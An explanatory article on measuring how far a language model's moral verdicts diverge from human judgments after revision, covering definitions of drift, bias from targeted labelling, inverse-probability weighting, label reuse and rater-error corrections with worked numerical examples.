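# Unbiased estimation of moral drift rates from actively selected human labels

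## What a moral drift rate measures

Moral drift is the movement of an AI model's moral judgments away from the judgments people make about the same situations. A moral drift rate, measured after a model is revised, is the share of situations on a fixed list for which the model's answer differs from the human one.

Such a number is needed because of how developers revise large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some training methods let the model supply its own feedback, without a person involved. In self-critique, a model comments on its own answers and learns from the corrected versions. In self-judged training, it compares several of its own answers and learns to produce more of the kind it preferred. If the model's standard for a good moral answer shifts, its scores shift too, so the direct way to see the gap between its standard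 and people's is to ask people again. Human answers are scarce, and evaluators tend to use them on the cases where the model has changed most. Estimating a rate for the whole list from those selected cases requires statistical methods, but the rate must first be defined.

### A model that grades its own moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, on its own judgments of its moral arguments. The 156 dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and a logic solver confirmed that each one contains two duties that cannot both be met. The model argued every dilemma from five ethical frameworks, including Kantian and utilitarian ethics, which made 780 prompts, and it wrote eight answers to each prompt. It then compared all 28 pairs of answers to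 each prompt for the quality of the argument. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference that reversed with the order counted as a tie. The training step then made the winning kind of answer more likely.

Training made the model's verdicts more consistent, but a reviewer who checked only consistency would have missed a drop in accuracy on another test. The researchers gave the model 680 deliberately ambiguous two-option dilemmas from MoralChoice, then repeated them with the options in reverse order. Reversing the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. On MORABLES, where the model has to pick the right moral for a fable from five candidates, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, a drop of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). On everyday advice posts, the model sided with whichever party was narrating about as often as before, and it accepted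 the user's framing of the problem slightly more often.

The study covers only one model size, with one training run per configuration, so its intervals reflect variation between test items but not between training runs. Two variants of the training did show the same split between steadiness and accuracy. No person rated the trained model's arguments. MORABLES has only one reference moral per fable, so "accuracy" there means agreement with that moral. The three-point fall is decent evidence that a consistency check cannot replace a comparison with people, but weak evidence about how far self-judged training moves models in general.

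### Three quantities that share one name

A *case* is a described situation that the model and people each judge morally. The *pool* is the fixed list of cases the reported rate covers. The model's *verdict* is its answer on a case under a fixed prompt and settings, here either "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The *human reference* is the human judgment that the evaluator compares with this verdict. Because people disagree with one another, its definition must state who answers and how their answers are combined.

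The *loss* on a case is 1 if the verdict and the human reference differ, and 0 if they agree. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), a paper on estimating a model's error from few labels, writes the average loss over a pool of $N$ cases as

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$. With losses of 0 and 1 this average is simply a proportion: the number of divergences divided by the number of cases. It is the *drift rate* of the revised model. Nobody can compute it exactly without a human reference for every case in the pool, so in practice an evaluator estimates it from the cases that people have labelled.

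The *verdict change rate* is the share of the pool on which the old and the revised model give different verdicts. The evaluator can measure it without human labels by running both models over the pool and counting the *changed cases*.

*Net drift* is the revised model's drift rate minus the old model's rate of divergence from the same human reference. Measuring it requires human labels. A negative value means the revision brought the model closer to the human reference.

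People use "drift" for the drift rate, the net drift and the verdict change rate, and confusing them leads to mistakes. Despite its name, a drift rate is a level. A model that diverged from people on 9% of cases both before and after a revision has a drift rate of 9% and a net drift of zero. A high verdict change rate can accompany improvement, because a changed verdict may be a correction. Each changed case can add or remove at most one divergence, so a revision that changes 8% of verdicts cannot produce a net drift of more than 8 points in either direction. But the verdict change rate doesn't limit the drift rate itself, since the old model may have diverged from people on many cases that the revision left alone.

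In the DeepMind fable test, if we use the reference moral as the human reference, the trained model's drift rate is 46.6% and its net drift is +3.1 points. The flip rate under reordered options is a different measure because it compares a model with itself.

Comparisons between model generations can easily leave out human judgments. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, found that newer releases from most providers follow moral rules more strictly than older ones in its basic scenarios. This shows that the models changed, but whether the newer ones are closer to human judgment depends on how people answer the same scenarios.

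### Whose cases, and whose judgments

The evaluator has to fix the pool of cases before looking at results. If someone adds fifty troubling cases after seeing where the revised model changed, the rate goes up because the pool changed, and it can no longer be compared with last month's. Fixing the pool also lets the evaluator state each case's chance of being sent to a human rater, which every later correction depends on. The model must stay fixed too. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), an earlier paper on evaluation with few labels, keeps the evaluated model unchanged throughout because the quantity of interest is that model's own risk.

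A drift rate measured on a pool describes that pool. It generalizes to a wider population, such as all the moral questions that users send to a chatbot, only if the evaluator drew the pool at random from that population. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) states formally that the average from a random sample is unbiased for the wider population when the pool came from that population.

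A pool of cases that is easy to collect can consist mostly of one kind. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The posts date from January to March 2025, and the researchers excluded those under 1,000 characters. The models they tested blamed the other party in 55.6% of their initial verdicts, which matches the forum's usual tendency, and the researchers warn that the forum's users are demographically and culturally skewed. A drift rate measured on these posts would describe verdicts on long, one-sided accounts of personal conflict, and would be a poor guide to verdicts on medical triage.

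Two studies of larger models show how much these choices can affect the result. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models and a nationally representative sample of Americans rated the severity of small wrongs, such as copying a classmate's answers, described in 116 vignettes. For almost all providers, the larger and more capable models' ratings were further from the human ratings. These models rated breaches of loyalty and authority less severely than people did, and gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty. In contrast, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found that larger models were closer to human preferences. Across 75 model configurations, a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%.

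The two results can both be right. Takemoto's cases were computer-generated accidents in which a self-driving car must hit one party or another, and his human reference was the Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. Kirgis had few questions and one human sample, as he acknowledges, and his design cannot show which stage of training caused the pattern. The measures also differ. Takemoto measured the distance between two sets of nine averages, such as how strongly a respondent favours the young over the old. A model could match people on all nine and still disagree with them on many single dilemmas, and a drift rate counts those disagreements. The claim that larger models drift further from people therefore can't be checked until the cases, the people and the loss are specified.

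### Why the question has to stay the same

A verdict depends on the particular prompt more than one might hope. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model rewrite Reddit posts in ways meant to preserve the conflict, then asked four other models to judge the originals and the rewrites. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
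|---|---|
| A trivial detail or one sentence of the post | 7.5% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict, free-form reply | 55.0% |

The small rewordings in the first row changed verdicts little more often than chance would, since the four models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when asked the identical question again. The rates in the other rows are well above that noise, but they have other weaknesses: a change of narrator can alter what a reader infers about intent, the prompt-layout figures rest on 100 original posts, and a classifier had to infer the verdicts in the last row from free text. The scheme also had five verdict categories, which leaves more room for flips than a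 choice of two. Even so, 58% of the flips that followed edits to the posts moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or back.

A smaller test suggests more stability under rewording. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that five newer models kept their verdict on 90% to 100% of paraphrased pairs, but he tested only ten pairs, so that range is imprecise. In his main experiment, he kept each model's weights fixed and switched on its reasoning mode, so that it worked through the question before answering. Across 100 scenarios, this changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. An evaluator who ran the old model in one mode and the revised model in the other could therefore report a verdict change rate of 9% even if the two models had identical weights.

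The answer format also affects a model's moral judgments. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying whether the question asked for approval or opposition, which option came first, and what the options were called. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action far less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The gap was 0.91 out of a possible 1, though some of the data behind that figure were incomplete. Most of the gap came from the answer word, and the rest came from its position. Newer models were not reliably less biased than older ones.

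These effects remain when the prompt is fixed, so a drift rate is always defined for a stated wording, option order and reasoning mode. Using the same prompt for two models keeps differences between prompts from being mistaken for differences between the models. An evaluator who distrusts any single wording can define the verdict as the majority answer over a balanced set of wordings, which requires more model runs but no more human labels.

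The record should also include the model's exact version and the date, because providers can update the model behind a name without telling users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was run twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second run, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

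### Bias, variance and standard error

Once the pool and the verdicts are fixed, the drift rate is a definite but unknown number. An estimate of it depends on which cases get labels.

If a model diverges from people on two cases in a pool of five, the true rate is 40%. An evaluator who can label only two cases picks one of the ten possible pairs at random. One pair contains both divergences and gives an estimate of 100%; six contain one and give 50%; three contain none and give 0%. No pair gives 40%, but the average over all ten is (100 + 6 × 50 + 0) / 10 = 40%. A procedure, meaning the way of choosing cases together with the formula applied to them, is *unbiased* if its estimates average to the true rate over repeated sampling. This does not guarantee that any single estimate is accurate.

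*Variance* measures how far a single estimate tends to miss, as the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average. Here it is (60² + 6 × 10² + 3 × 40²) / 10 = 900. Its square root, the *standard error*, is 30 percentage points and gives the typical size of a miss in the same units as the rate. With three labels instead of two, the estimate is still unbiased and the standard error falls to 20 points. More labels would not reduce bias in the same way, because a procedure that selects divergent cases too often can keep doing so however many labels it collects.

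*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* describes the plain average of a random sample as unbiased but typically high in variance. Choosing cases more cleverly can give a smaller standard error for the same number of labels, but it can also bias the estimate.

### The example pool

We will compare the methods on an invented pool of 10,000 cases. The old and revised models give different verdicts on 800 of them. The human answers are also invented, and a real evaluator would not know them.

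| | Cases | Revised model diverges from people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cases | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Unchanged cases | 9,200 | 460 | 5% |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 780 | 7.8% |

The verdict change rate is 8% and the drift rate is 7.8%. Their similarity is coincidental and misleading, because they count largely different cases: 460 of the 780 divergences are on verdicts that did not change. With only two possible verdicts, the old model must have diverged from people on the 480 changed cases where the revised model agrees with them. This puts net drift at −1.6 points, meaning that the revision left the model slightly closer to people than before.

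The evaluator can get labels for up to 400 cases. The simplest way to choose them is a *random audit*, which draws all 400 at random from the whole pool. It would find about 31 divergences on average. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated rate is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, here $\sqrt{0.078 \times 0.922/400}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly two audits in three would give an estimate between 6.5% and 9.1%.

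## Why labels from targeted cases overstate drift

An evaluator who can collect only 400 labels has good reason to use them on cases where the model changed. Suppose she draws all 400 at random from the 800 changed cases in the example pool. The revised model disagrees with people on 40% of changed cases, so about 160 of her labels will show a divergence. The plain average of her labels is then about 40%, while the drift rate of the pool is 7.8%. Even if every label is correct, the average overstates drift because she sampled only changed cases.

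### The covariance formula

Let $p_i$ be the *selection probability* of case $i$, the chance that the evaluator chooses it for labelling, and let $\ell_i$ be its loss. Over repeated draws each case turns up in proportion to $p_i$, so the plain average of the labelled losses centres on $\sum p_i \ell_i / \sum p_i$. Subtracting the pool rate $R$ leaves the bias:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ell_i - \bar{p}\,R}{\bar{p}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\ell)}{\bar{p}} ,$$

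where $\bar{p}$ is the average selection probability. The covariance runs over the whole pool, labelled or not. It is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when the cases most likely to get a label are also the ones where the model tends to diverge. The formula is exact if the evaluator fixes the number of labels in advance.

When all 400 labels go to the 800 changed cases, $p$ is 0.5 for those cases and 0 for the other 9,200, so $\bar{p}$ is 0.04. The average product is 0.5 × 320 / 10,000 = 0.016. The covariance is 0.016 − 0.04 × 0.078 = 0.01288, and dividing by 0.04 gives 0.322, which is the 32.2-point gap between 40% and 7.8%. Milder targeting produces a smaller bias of the same kind.

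| Where the 400 labels go | $p$, changed cases | $p$, unchanged cases | Expected plain average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of the pool | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7.8% | 0 |
| 200 changed, 200 unchanged | 0.25 | 0.022 | 22.5% | +14.7 points |
| 400 changed | 0.50 | 0 | 40.0% | +32.2 points |

Survey statisticians know this formula from the problem of nonresponse. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes the covariance as the correlation between $p$ and the outcome times their standard deviations. The bias vanishes if selection is uncorrelated with the outcome, or if every case has the same chance of selection. In the example, the correlation is only 0.35, but the bias is large because the standard deviation of the selection probabilities is more than three times their mean. Survey researchers have to estimate response probabilities because people decide whether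 to take part, whereas an evaluator who selects cases by a written random rule knows the selection probabilities exactly.

Tests on real models show the same inflation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another, then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. At least one of the five models failed the check on 23.9% of 1,000 requests drawn at random, and on 82.1% of 1,000 drawn from requests on which the five disagreed strongly. Part of that rise is to be expected, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one, but the share of requests on which all five failed also rose, from 1.1% to 5.1%. The judges were three language models, not people, deciding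 by majority vote, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Noisy judging could shift both figures, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of 58 points.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, measured the bias in settings where they could also compute the true error. They held a model fixed and chose cases by rules that favour unusual or surprising ones. The plain average of the model's error on those cases overestimated its true error on a toy regression problem and on images of handwritten digits. The bias was small on images of clothing, so targeting cases does not always distort the estimate much.

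### When targeting understates drift

The covariance can also be negative. When there are only two groups of cases and the labels are drawn at random from the targeted one, the formula reduces to the untargeted share of the pool times the difference between the two groups' divergence rates. Here that is 0.92 × (40% − 5%) = 32.2 percentage points.

Suppose the revision had mostly corrected errors, so that the revised model diverged from people on 16 of the 800 changed cases, or 2%, with the same 460 divergences elsewhere. The drift rate would be 4.76%, but 400 labels on changed cases would give an estimate of about 2%. That estimate would be less than half the true rate, because most of the divergences would be in verdicts that the revision did not change.

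The sign of the bias depends on whether changed cases diverge more or less often than the rest, not on whether the revision helped. In the example pool, the revision brought the model's judgments slightly closer to people's, yet targeting still overstates drift fivefold. An evaluator also can't assume that a revision mainly corrects errors, since De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a drop in fable accuracy.

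Evaluators also target cases on which the model itself is unsure. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) expect this to overstate a model's error too, since uncertain cases tend to be harder than average, and expect the effect to be stronger for overconfident models. The covariance formula suggests one reason. An overconfident model is nearly certain about most cases, so if the chance of selection rises in proportion to uncertainty, a small group of cases receives most of the labels. The selection probabilities then vary more relative to their mean, which increases the bias. Many confident errors would push the estimate the other way, because they weaken the link between uncertainty and error, and selection by uncertainty tends to miss them.

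A bias that varies between models also makes comparisons between them misleading. A second revision might change only 400 verdicts, diverge from people on 320 of them, and diverge on 460 unchanged cases. Its drift rate would be 7.8%, the same as the first revision's. But labeling 400 changed cases from each revision would give estimates of about 40% for the first and 80% for the second, and a reviewer would conclude that the second had drifted twice as much.

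### More labels, same error

The number of labels does not appear in the formula. Doubling every selection probability doubles both the covariance and $\bar{p}$, so their ratio does not change. An evaluator who labels all 800 changed cases eliminates sampling error and gets exactly 40%, which is still 32.2 points too high. With 400 labels, the usual calculation would give her a 95% interval of about 35% to 45%, and collecting more labels would narrow that interval around 40%.

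In the experiments in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021), the bias approached zero only as the labels came to cover the whole pool. If our evaluator labels the 800 changed cases first and then works through the others at random, her plain average after 5,000 labels is 10.6%. That is still 2.8 points too high, about twice the standard error of a random audit with 400 labels.

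A related identity makes it possible to say how many random labels a biased sample is worth. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, take it from work that the statistician Meng published in 2018. If a share $f$ of the pool has labels, the error of the plain average is exactly

$$\rho \,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses in the pool and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the pool, between having a label and having a loss. Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation. Setting this error equal to the typical error of a random sample gives an equivalent sample size of roughly $\frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{1}{\rho^2}$.

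Even a very small $\rho$ greatly reduces accuracy when the population is large. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) cites Meng's estimate for surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between being in the data and voting for Trump was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people were no more accurate than answers from about 400 randomly chosen voters who all responded truthfully. Deliberate targeting is far more selective. For 400 labels on changed cases, $\rho$ is about 0.25 and the equivalent sample size is 0.7, so those labels measure the pool's drift rate less accurately than one label on a randomly chosen case.

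The evaluator can't detect the problem by studying her labels more closely. As Kawano and colleagues point out, the selected sample alone does not determine $\rho$, because $\rho$ also depends on the outcomes of the unselected cases.

### Cases with no chance of selection

The evaluator can remove the bias by weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its selection probability, as long as every case in the pool had a known probability above zero. Targeting usually breaks this condition. If a rule ranks 10,000 cases by suspicion and selects the top 400, those 400 have a selection probability of 1 and the other 9,600 have a probability of 0. Reweighting the labelled cases cannot make them represent the ones the rule excluded.

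Farquhar and colleagues worked out what a weighted estimate $\hat{R}$ gives when some set of cases $I$ has no chance of selection. For a fixed pool their expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] = R - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in I} \ell_i .$$

The weighted estimate is too low by the number of divergences among the excluded cases divided by the size of the whole pool. In the example, each of the 400 labelled cases had a selection probability of 0.5, so it counts twice. The 160 observed divergences become 320, and the estimate is 320 / 10,000 = 3.2%. The 460 divergences among the unchanged cases, which were excluded, account for the missing 4.6 percentage points. Weighting therefore turns an estimate that was 32.2 points too high into one that is 4.6 points too low. Dividing by the 800 changed cases instead of 10,000 gives 40% again, which is correct for the changed cases but doesn't estimate the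 rate among the unchanged ones.

Losses are never negative, so a weighted estimate of this kind is on average no higher than the drift rate. The average shortfall can't exceed the excluded share of the pool. Leaving out 2% of cases therefore lowers the estimate by at most 2 percentage points on average, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a small bias may be worthwhile if it allows a useful selection rule. In our example the rule excludes 92% of the pool, so the limit is 92 points.

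The remedy is to make the selection partly random before labelling starts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The evaluator can convert the suspicion scores into selection probabilities that rise with the score but never reach zero, or she can pick a case uniformly at random a fixed fraction of the time and take the top-scored case otherwise. If one pick in ten is random, about 40 of the 400 labels are drawn at random from the remaining pool, and each low-scored case has about a 0.4% chance of being labelled. That is enough to remove the bias, although a single divergence among those cases would add about 2.5 percentage points to the estimate.

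A case's probability of being selected can be above zero but still too small to matter. Murray and colleagues criticize the regression experiments by Farquhar and colleagues for this reason. Those experiments turned scores into probabilities so steeply that the rule almost always took the top case. Kossen and colleagues guarded against the problem by giving every case a minimum probability, whatever its score.

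### Labels that have already trained the model

Targeted labels also show a developer where the model needs correcting. If the developer trains on them and then reuses them as a test, the test will understate drift rather than overstate it.

The random audit, which has no selection bias, finds about 31 divergences in 400 cases. Suppose the developer trains the model on these labels until it matches all 400, then scores it again on the same cases. The measured drift rate is now 0%. If the training fixed the 31 cases and changed nothing else, 749 divergences remain in the pool and the true rate is 7.5%. Weighting can't correct this, because every loss in the sample is zero and so is any weighted sum of them.

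Farquhar and colleagues call the error from selection *statistical bias* and the error from reuse *overfitting bias*. Statistical bias depends on which cases were labeled, and it affects measurements even when the model was not trained on those cases. Overfitting bias arises because the model has adapted to the labels, so its losses on those cases no longer resemble its losses elsewhere. Their proofs that weighting removes statistical bias assume that the model was chosen independently of the labels, and training on the labels violates that assumption.

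The two biases usually have opposite signs, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that they can partly cancel while a model is learning. They trained models on actively selected data, with and without the corrective weights. The weights improved the result for linear regression, which has little room to overfit, but made a neural network with about 80,000 parameters slightly worse at reading digits. In the network, overfitting made the error look too small by about as much as the selection of hard cases made it look too large, so correcting only for selection left the bias from overfitting in place.

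Murray and colleagues dispute this explanation. They used a type of network that overfits less. If the biases cancel, the weights should have improved this network, but they did not. They argue that overfitting adds to a model's error whatever other biases are present, so nothing cancels, and that the weights failed to help because they add variance. The two groups disagree about how models learn, but both found that the plain average overestimates a fixed model's error and that weighting corrects this.

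Under either account, letting biases cancel does not help in testing. If an evaluator combines 200 fresh labels on changed cases with 200 that the developer has already trained on, she averages roughly 40% with 0% and reports about 20%. That number depends on the mix of labels and would match the pool's drift rate only by chance. Kossen and colleagues accept that a biased loss can help in training but conclude that evaluators should minimize bias in testing.

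An evaluator should therefore decide what each label is for before collecting it, and should not use measurement labels to train the model, adjust its prompt or choose between candidate versions. Picking the best of ten versions on the same 400 labels also fits the model to those labels, though less thoroughly. The rule applies only to the model under test. An evaluator can still use the labels to train other tools, as Kossen and colleagues did when they retrained a separate model on the test labels as they came in, to decide which case to label next.

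When people can judge only a few hundred cases, holding some labels out for testing leaves fewer for training, so there is some interest in using the same labels for both. *Actively Testing Your Model While It Learns* (2023) combines selecting cases for training with selecting cases for testing, and claims an unbiased estimate of the model's error during training. This requires an estimator designed for the purpose, because a plain average of the error over labels the model has trained on is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

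Once a measurement is finished, the developer can release its labels for training, but measuring the next revision then requires a new sample. The evaluator can draw it from the same pool. The estimate stays unbiased for that pool because some of the cases used in training will turn up again in their proper proportion, but it becomes less reliable as a measure of drift outside the pool. In the example with 31 corrections, the pool's rate falls to 7.5%, while the rate among the 9,600 cases outside the training set is still 7.8%, which is the better guide to situations not covered in training. Labels can also reach a model without anyone deciding to use them. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* notes the constant risk that evaluation data leaks into training, and concludes that evaluators have to keep gathering new data.

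## Choosing and collecting the human judgments

An evaluator can base the human reference on the majority verdict of a defined population, the answer of a randomly drawn member of that population, or a panel's verdict after discussion, and this choice alone can double the reported rate.

### Majority, random person or panel

Let $a_i$ be the share of the population that disagrees with the model on case $i$. With the majority verdict as the reference, the loss is 1 when $a_i$ is above one half and 0 otherwise, so the drift rate is the share of cases on which most people reject the model's verdict. The example pool uses this reference. It is practical because each case has one answer and a developer can read through the divergent cases one by one.

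Critics object that a popular judgment can still be wrong. Majorities have accepted practices that later generations condemned, and a model that disagreed with those majorities would have been right. Kirgis asks whether matching a human baseline should be the goal. A defender can answer that a drift rate measures distance from certain people's judgments, not whether those judgments are right. That defence weakens once a developer trains models to lower the rate, because the models are then being trained to match majority opinion.

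Another objection is that a majority verdict hides disagreement, since a 51–49 split gets the same label as a unanimous verdict. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) argues that moral dilemmas rarely have a single correct answer and criticizes evaluations that look only at the majority opinion.

The random-person rate keeps that information. It is the average of the disagreement shares,

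$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i ,$$

or the chance that a random person disagrees with the model on a random case. Suppose opinion on a case splits 55 to 45 and the revised model moves from the larger side to the smaller. The majority-based loss jumps from 0 to 1, but $a_i$ rises only from 0.45 to 0.55. The drawback is that $A$ cannot reach zero where people disagree. If one person in ten dissents on every case, a model that matches every majority still scores 10%. Nor does $A$ escape the objection that majorities can be wrong, since the verdict that minimizes $a_i$ is always the majority's.

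A panel discusses each case before it decides. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, distinguish changes of mind caused by reflection from those caused by fatigue or wandering attention, and argue that AI systems should follow only the former. Discussion is one way to encourage reflection. A drift rate based on panel verdicts is the share of cases on which the model differs from people's considered judgment, which may not be what the public thinks now. Confident speakers can sway a panel, and agreement within one panel is weak evidence that another would agree, so checking reliability takes two panels on the same cases. Panels also take more rater time. If six people discuss each case and each spends five times as long on it as a lone rater would, a budget of 1,200 individual ratings covers only 40 cases, and the standard error at the example's drift rate would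 be about 4.2 percentage points. A panel may be more useful for checking a small random sample of majority verdicts.

Each reference also depends on the population that supplied its judgments. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) found in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* that 12 of 13 models blamed the narrator less often than Reddit users did, and that all 13 did so less often than a Chinese benchmark's labels. They caution that these baselines reflect specific populations rather than representative samples. Kirgis recommends combining several human samples, which makes sense if each is drawn from the population the evaluator has named, but pooling students with forum users does not show what a national majority would judge.

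### How much people disagree

Recent data suggest that one dissenter in ten is a low figure for everyday dilemmas. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators chose the preferable action in 100 such dilemmas, with the consequences written out. Each pair agreed in only 65% to 69% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.30 and 0.38. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed, because the same annotators agreed almost perfectly about what would be best for the person described.

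Russo and colleagues had far more judgments per case, about 32. Their dataset pairs 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with 51,776 verdicts by commenters. They grouped the dilemmas by the size of the majority, in bands such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and found almost the same number in each band. This implies that, on average, roughly a quarter of the verdicts on a dilemma went against the majority. However, the commenters chose which posts to answer, and people may post a quarrel because it is hard to judge.

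The gap between models and people in that study grew as consensus fell. For GPT models, the share of "acceptable" answers differed from the human share by 25 points on average and by about 34 points on the most evenly split dilemmas. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how models and people choose between transplant patients, also reports close agreement on clear cases and sharp divergence on contested ones. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because a model that always gave the majority verdict would show a gap equal to the size of the minority, which is small on clear cases and close to 50 points on even splits.

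Individuals also answer the same question inconsistently. Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled. Among the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed about 6% to 20% of the time. Answers were steadier when nearly every feature favoured the same patient than when the features conflicted. The study extends the design of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which had groups of 30 and 82 people. Because 1,410 people had started, those who remained may have been more careful than typical raters, so the true instability could be higher.

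### How rater error inflates the rate

With a majority reference, a rater makes an error whenever her answer differs from the population's majority verdict. She may have misread the case, or she may sincerely hold the minority view. Let $e$ be the chance of such an error, and assume for now that it is the same on every case and independent between raters. With only two possible verdicts, an error turns a divergence into an agreement, or an agreement into a divergence. If the true drift rate is $d$ and each case has one rater, the expected observed rate is

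$$d(1-e) + (1-d)e = d + e(1-2d) .$$

For the example pool, with $d$ = 7.8% and $e$ = 10%, this gives an observed rate of 16.2%. The model agrees with the majority on most cases, so far more agreements are misrecorded as disagreements than the reverse, and the errors don't cancel. Almost all of the extra 8.4 points come from the unchanged cases, where the observed rate rises from 5% to 14%. Among changed cases it rises only from 40% to 42%.

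Asking several people about each case and taking the majority answer reduces the error. With three raters, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens on 2.8% of cases. With five, it is wrong on 0.9%. However, a fixed number of ratings then covers fewer cases. The example's 400 labels, at three ratings each, require 1,200 ratings, which the evaluator could use in other ways.

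| Raters per case | Cases | Expected estimate | Bias | Standard error | Bias and sampling error combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 16.2% | +8.4 points | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 10.2% | +2.4 points | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 240 | 8.5% | +0.7 points | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. Seven raters on 171 cases would reduce the bias to 0.2 points but raise the standard error to 2.1, so five is about right for these numbers. More raters are needed when they disagree more often. Two raters who each err independently with probability $e$ disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of cases, so the agreement rates in *Moral Safety in LLMs* correspond to an $e$ of about 20%. At that error rate, even five raters per case would leave a bias of 4.9 points.

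Selection weights cannot remove this bias, because they correct only for which cases received labels. If the labels contain errors, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the rate the same raters would have produced by labeling all 10,000 cases, which is 16.2% with one rater per case.

### Correcting with repeat ratings

An evaluator who knows $e$ can solve the formula for the true rate. If $r$ is the observed rate with one rater per case,

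$$d = \frac{r-e}{1-2e} .$$

With $r$ = 16.2% and $e$ = 10%, this gives 7.8%. The division also multiplies the standard error by 1.25, so the corrected estimate from 1,200 single ratings has a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 1.1.

In practice she has to estimate $e$, and she can do so by having different people rate the same cases. If a share $D$ of the pairs disagree, then

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2} .$$

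Disagreement on 18% of pairs gives an $e$ of 10%. An error in $e$ shifts the corrected drift rate by almost as much. An evaluator who took $e$ to be 8% in the example would report a drift rate of 9.8%, so she needs many repeat ratings to estimate $e$ well. If she spends the 1,200 ratings on 1,000 cases and rates 200 of them twice, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 2.1 points. If she gets two ratings on each of 600 cases, it is about 1.3 points, which is better than the uncorrected five-rater design as long as the assumptions hold.

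The repeat ratings must come from different people. Someone with a firm minority view will give the same answer twice, so repeat ratings by one person detect only that person's inconsistency. Estimating $e$ that way makes it too low and the corrected drift rate too high. Different raters can also make the same mistake, for instance when an ambiguous sentence misleads all of them. Their agreement then makes $e$ look smaller than it is, and neither more raters nor the correction will reveal the problem. A short pilot in which raters explain their answers can catch some of these cases.

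### Why one rater is enough for the random-person rate

Under the random-person reference, 16.2% is the correct answer. A rating from one person drawn at random from the population differs from the model's verdict with probability exactly $a_i$, so averaging these disagreements over randomly drawn cases gives an unbiased estimate of $A$. Minority views are part of what $A$ measures and need no correction, but misreadings and slips still distort the estimate.

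With one rater per case, the evaluator also gets the smallest standard error for the money. For a total of $B$ ratings, split so that each case gets $K$ independent raters, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{K\,\mathrm{Var}(a) + \overline{a(1-a)}}{B} ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is the variance of the disagreement shares across cases and $\overline{a(1-a)}$ is the average variance of a single answer within a case. Raising $K$ only increases the numerator. With 1,200 ratings in the example, the standard error is 1.1 points for one rater per case, 1.4 for three and 1.6 for five.

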